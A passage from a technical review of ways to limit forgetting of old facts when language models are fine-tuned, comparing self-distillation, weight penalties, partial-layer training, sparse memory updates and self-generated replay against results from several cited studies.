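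The method needs a frozen copy of the model to act as a teacher, an extra forward pass through that copy for each batch, and a set of facts that the model already knows. A teacher frozen before any fine-tuning slowed learning and gave the worst accuracy on old facts, perhaps because it made it harder for the model to learn the question format. Teachers frozen after more than one pass through the training data had already lost some old facts.

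### Why limits on weight changes work less well

Penalizing changes to the weights is simpler because it needs no teacher. Kaplan and colleagues compared several such methods in the same setup, using the best settings for each.

| Method | Held-out old facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls every weight towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
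| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Their explanation is that the size of a write doesn't indicate which old facts it will damage. For a new fact, that size is $\eta\,\lVert v_{new}-\bar v\rVert\,\lVert k_{new}\rVert$, which contains no old key. In the two-key example, the shortest move that stores the second fact nearly erases the first, so a penalty on distance favours the harmful move.

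Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to avoid this. It estimates each weight's importance from how strongly the outputs for old data depend on it, and penalises changes to important weights more. The method works perfectly in the two-key example because the first answer depends only on the first weight. But if the first key were (0.71, 0.71), both weights would be equally important, and the method would reduce to a plain distance penalty. One number per weight can't represent a direction that involves many weights. The method also needs old data to calculate importance. Pretraining data weren't available, so Kaplan and colleagues used the known facts from the fine-tuning set, which may have made the method less effective. A much stronger penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the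 new ones.

The argument explains why distance penalties are weak better than it explains why self-distillation protects facts that never appear in training. The 8,000 known facts in the training data probably help protect these facts. Penalising changes in the model's outputs on the known facts resembles the term in closed-form editing that penalises changes for old keys, and should also protect other facts whose keys lie along the same directions. A run without the known facts would show how much they contribute.

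### Training only part of the network

When training changed only the attention layers, the model kept nearly all its old facts but learned just 1.0% of the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues then trained smaller parts of the network to see whether the choice of part mattered in itself.

| Part trained | New facts learned | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: key matrices | 0.6% | 92.7% |
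| Attention: query matrices | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Feed-forward: output matrices ($W_2$) | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward: input matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward: all | 94.1% | 78.2% |

They conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained. The results mostly support this, with one exception. Training the query matrices taught the model almost no new facts, yet it retained fewer old ones than after training $W_2$, perhaps because the model learned the question format less well.

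The amount that a part of the network can learn also isn't fixed. LocFT-BF stored thousands of facts by training $W_2$ in a single layer, with different training settings. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one type of attention matrix to prevent forgetting in the larger models. A developer who relies on freezing therefore has to check that the unfrozen weights aren't learning new facts.

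### Writing to a few memory slots

In an ordinary feed-forward layer, nearly every input uses nearly every weight. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which one feed-forward layer is replaced by a memory of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. A token reads only the 32 best-matching slots in each of four lookups. Leaving aside a gate on the output, the layer returns $\sum_i p_i(x)\,v_i$, where $p_i(x)$ is the weight that input $x$ gives to slot $i$. If training changes only the values in a set $T$ of slots, the overlap between a new fact and an old one is

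$$\sum_{i\in T} p_i(x_{new})\,p_i(x_{old})$$

This is exactly zero when the old question reads none of the slots in $T$.

Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so updating every slot that a new fact reads would still do harm. Lin and colleagues rank the slots by a score from document search:

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{B+1}{B_i+1}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, and $B_i$ is the number of batches that read it out of $B = 1{,}000$ batches of general text. A slot that every general batch reads scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. If only nine general batches read a slot, its share of the current batch's reads is multiplied by 4.6. Like the matrix $C^{-1}$ in ROME, the score steers writes away from what old inputs use heavily.

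They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact. The sparse updates changed at most 500 slots per step. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by scoring the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. When the methods had learned the new facts equally well, that score had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The ordinary model's score started at only about 0.14 out of 1, so even a large percentage drop was small in absolute terms.

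The comparison used the optimiser that worked best for each method. This was plain gradient descent for sparse updates and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, for the others. The difference in optimiser doesn't seem to explain the gap. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning either forgot less but learned little, or learned much more but lost nearly all of its score on Natural Questions.

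Few existing models have such a memory. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added one to three memory layers to an already trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They trained the new layers on general conversations, then trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions. They used TriviaQA to measure its old knowledge.

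| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse updates, original slot score | 34.6% | 25.5% |
| Sparse updates, new slot score | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

With the slot score from the 2025 experiment, the model learned almost nothing. The new score, which compares how often the model reads each slot on the batch and on general text, led to a gain of 2.5 points, about half that of the other methods. The added memory made the model about 10% larger. Replacing the feed-forward layers instead of adding to them lowered the TriviaQA score by 5 to 8 points. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that which slot score worked better depended on the training data.

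### Replaying text that the model wrote

In the synthetic biographies, even light replay kept most old facts, but the researchers had all the old data. Developers who fine-tune a published model usually don't have its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues replace those data with text that the model generates before fine-tuning begins. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target probabilities $q$ for this text, and the loss is

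$$L = L_{new} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The penalty has the same form as in self-distillation, but it applies to the replayed text instead of the new data. A simpler option is to train on the generated text as if it were ordinary data. Both give the same gradient on average, but ordinary training gives a noisier one because it uses a single sampled token at each position, while the penalty uses the full set of probabilities.

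In the largest test on a model trained from scratch, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics. With the penalty, the model learned the mathematics and forgot the least. Generated text worked as well as real pretraining data. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

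They then taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, the model still produced passages resembling web pages and code, which they used for replay. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data. Ordinary training on that other model's data did more harm than no replay, probably because the model also had to learn the new text.

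Replay also changes the choice of learning rate. In models with 6 million parameters that were trained on English and then Spanish, lowering the rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Beyond that, cutting the rate to a tenth preserved no more English and took ten times as many steps to reach the same result. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and forget little, so training finished much sooner. The penalty adds some computation to every step, because it uses a replay batch, which in most runs was a quarter the size of the new one.

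Self-generated replay fails when a model is close to saturation. The evidence on individual facts is also indirect, because Marek and colleagues measured benchmark scores and loss on general text. Most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters. A sample of generated text will rarely mention an obscure town, so replaying it probably protects that town's facts no better than estimating $C$ from Wikipedia text does.

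### What the replayed text should contain

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested the same kind of penalty on different text. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about engineering or recent medical research. The table gives averages over the six runs. Forgetting is the mean drop on five general benchmarks.

| Text that the penalty covers | Gain on new facts | Forgetting |
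|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
| Answers in the new data | 14.0 points | 20.6 points |
| Text generated from the start token | 15.6 points | 9.2 points |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

Shi and colleagues show that, near the starting weights, the penalty resists only weight changes that alter the model's outputs for the replayed text. It therefore protects the knowledge the model uses to predict that text.

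Most of the damage here was to the models' behaviour, however. The new answers were short, and after ordinary fine-tuning the median reply to a set of general instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on MMLU, the benchmark that tests factual knowledge most directly, fell by only 0.4 points without a penalty and by 1.3 points with the best one. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of four options. A model could therefore still be marked correct on a fact even if it would now answer the question with something outside those four, as happened with many old facts during a common shift. This makes the experiment weak evidence about preserving facts, though it is strong evidence about preserving a chat model's behaviour.

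It is also consistent with the success of self-distillation, which applied its penalty to the fine-tuning data. Half of those data were known facts of the same types as the held-out ones. Short engineering answers, by contrast, have little in common with requests for letters or code. Replaying instructions doubled the number of sequences per step, but training still took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model on the medical data.

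### Wording the new facts differently

The form of the new training data also affects how well a model retains old facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model twenty invented facts, one at a time. When they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, the figure was 46%.

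A second experiment separated the wording of an early fact from the wording of the ten facts that followed it.

| Early fact | Ten later facts | Early fact retained |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Repeated | 9.0% |
| Varied | Repeated | 7.8% |
| Repeated | Varied | 47.8% |
| Varied | Varied | 44.2% |

Only the wording of the later facts made a clear difference. One reason may be that repetition rewards the model for producing the new sentence whatever the question. When the model could no longer use an old fact after training on repeated sentences, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The repeated sentences also moved the weights further than varied ones did, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain part of the gap. Even with varied wording, the average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting dropped from 81%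 to 62% after twenty facts.

Adding a penalty that made each fact's LoRA update nearly orthogonal to earlier ones did not clearly improve retention, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The updates hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so it had little overlap to remove.

Distillation can be used to teach new facts, as well as in a penalty that protects old ones, if the teacher sees the new fact in its prompt. In the same sequence of twenty, the model retained 13% of earlier answers when the teacher wrote the training responses and 27% to 31% when the student wrote its own, compared with 46% after direct training on varied examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a related method whose teacher sees a worked example. That method learned more than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot substantially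 less. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls this kind of training signal "powerful yet fragile".

### Avoiding new facts or learning them safely

A model can stay accurate on old facts because the fine-tuning method protects them or because the model barely learns anything. Attention-only training and very strong weight penalties preserve old facts mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones. This isn't a drawback when a developer wants to teach a style or format and doesn't need the model to learn any new facts in the data.

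Kaplan and colleagues tested this case with the 15,000 Alpaca instructions. They used another language model to rate the quality of the replies by comparing them with reference answers.

| Method | Replies preferred to the reference | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention-only training | 47.2% | 86.0% |

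Both remedies left the model with more usable old facts than it had at the start, and self-distillation did so without a visible drop in quality. The test used 200 instructions and 229 old facts, so the differences between the two remedies could be noise.

Another option is to leave new facts out of the fine-tuning data. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on facts that it sometimes got right. About 3% of the facts it hadn't known moved into a better-known category. But 21% of the facts it had always answered correctly dropped out of that category, although some of that change came from randomness in the test. For a second round, the researchers added facts that the model had come to know better and replayed a fifth of the best-known ones in each pass. Training only on familiar facts therefore limits what the model can learn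 and doesn't fully protect what it already knows.

Methods for teaching new facts should be compared by how much the model forgets after learning the same amount. By this measure, self-distillation reduces forgetting in the experiments on individual facts, and so do sparse updates in the model that had a memory from the start. Self-generated replay reduces forgetting of general text when the model has spare capacity. It is unclear whether the version of sparse updates for existing models does the same, because it forgot less than LoRA but also learned about half as much. Stopping a LoRA run after the same 2.5-point gain would show whether the memory protects old facts or just slows learning.
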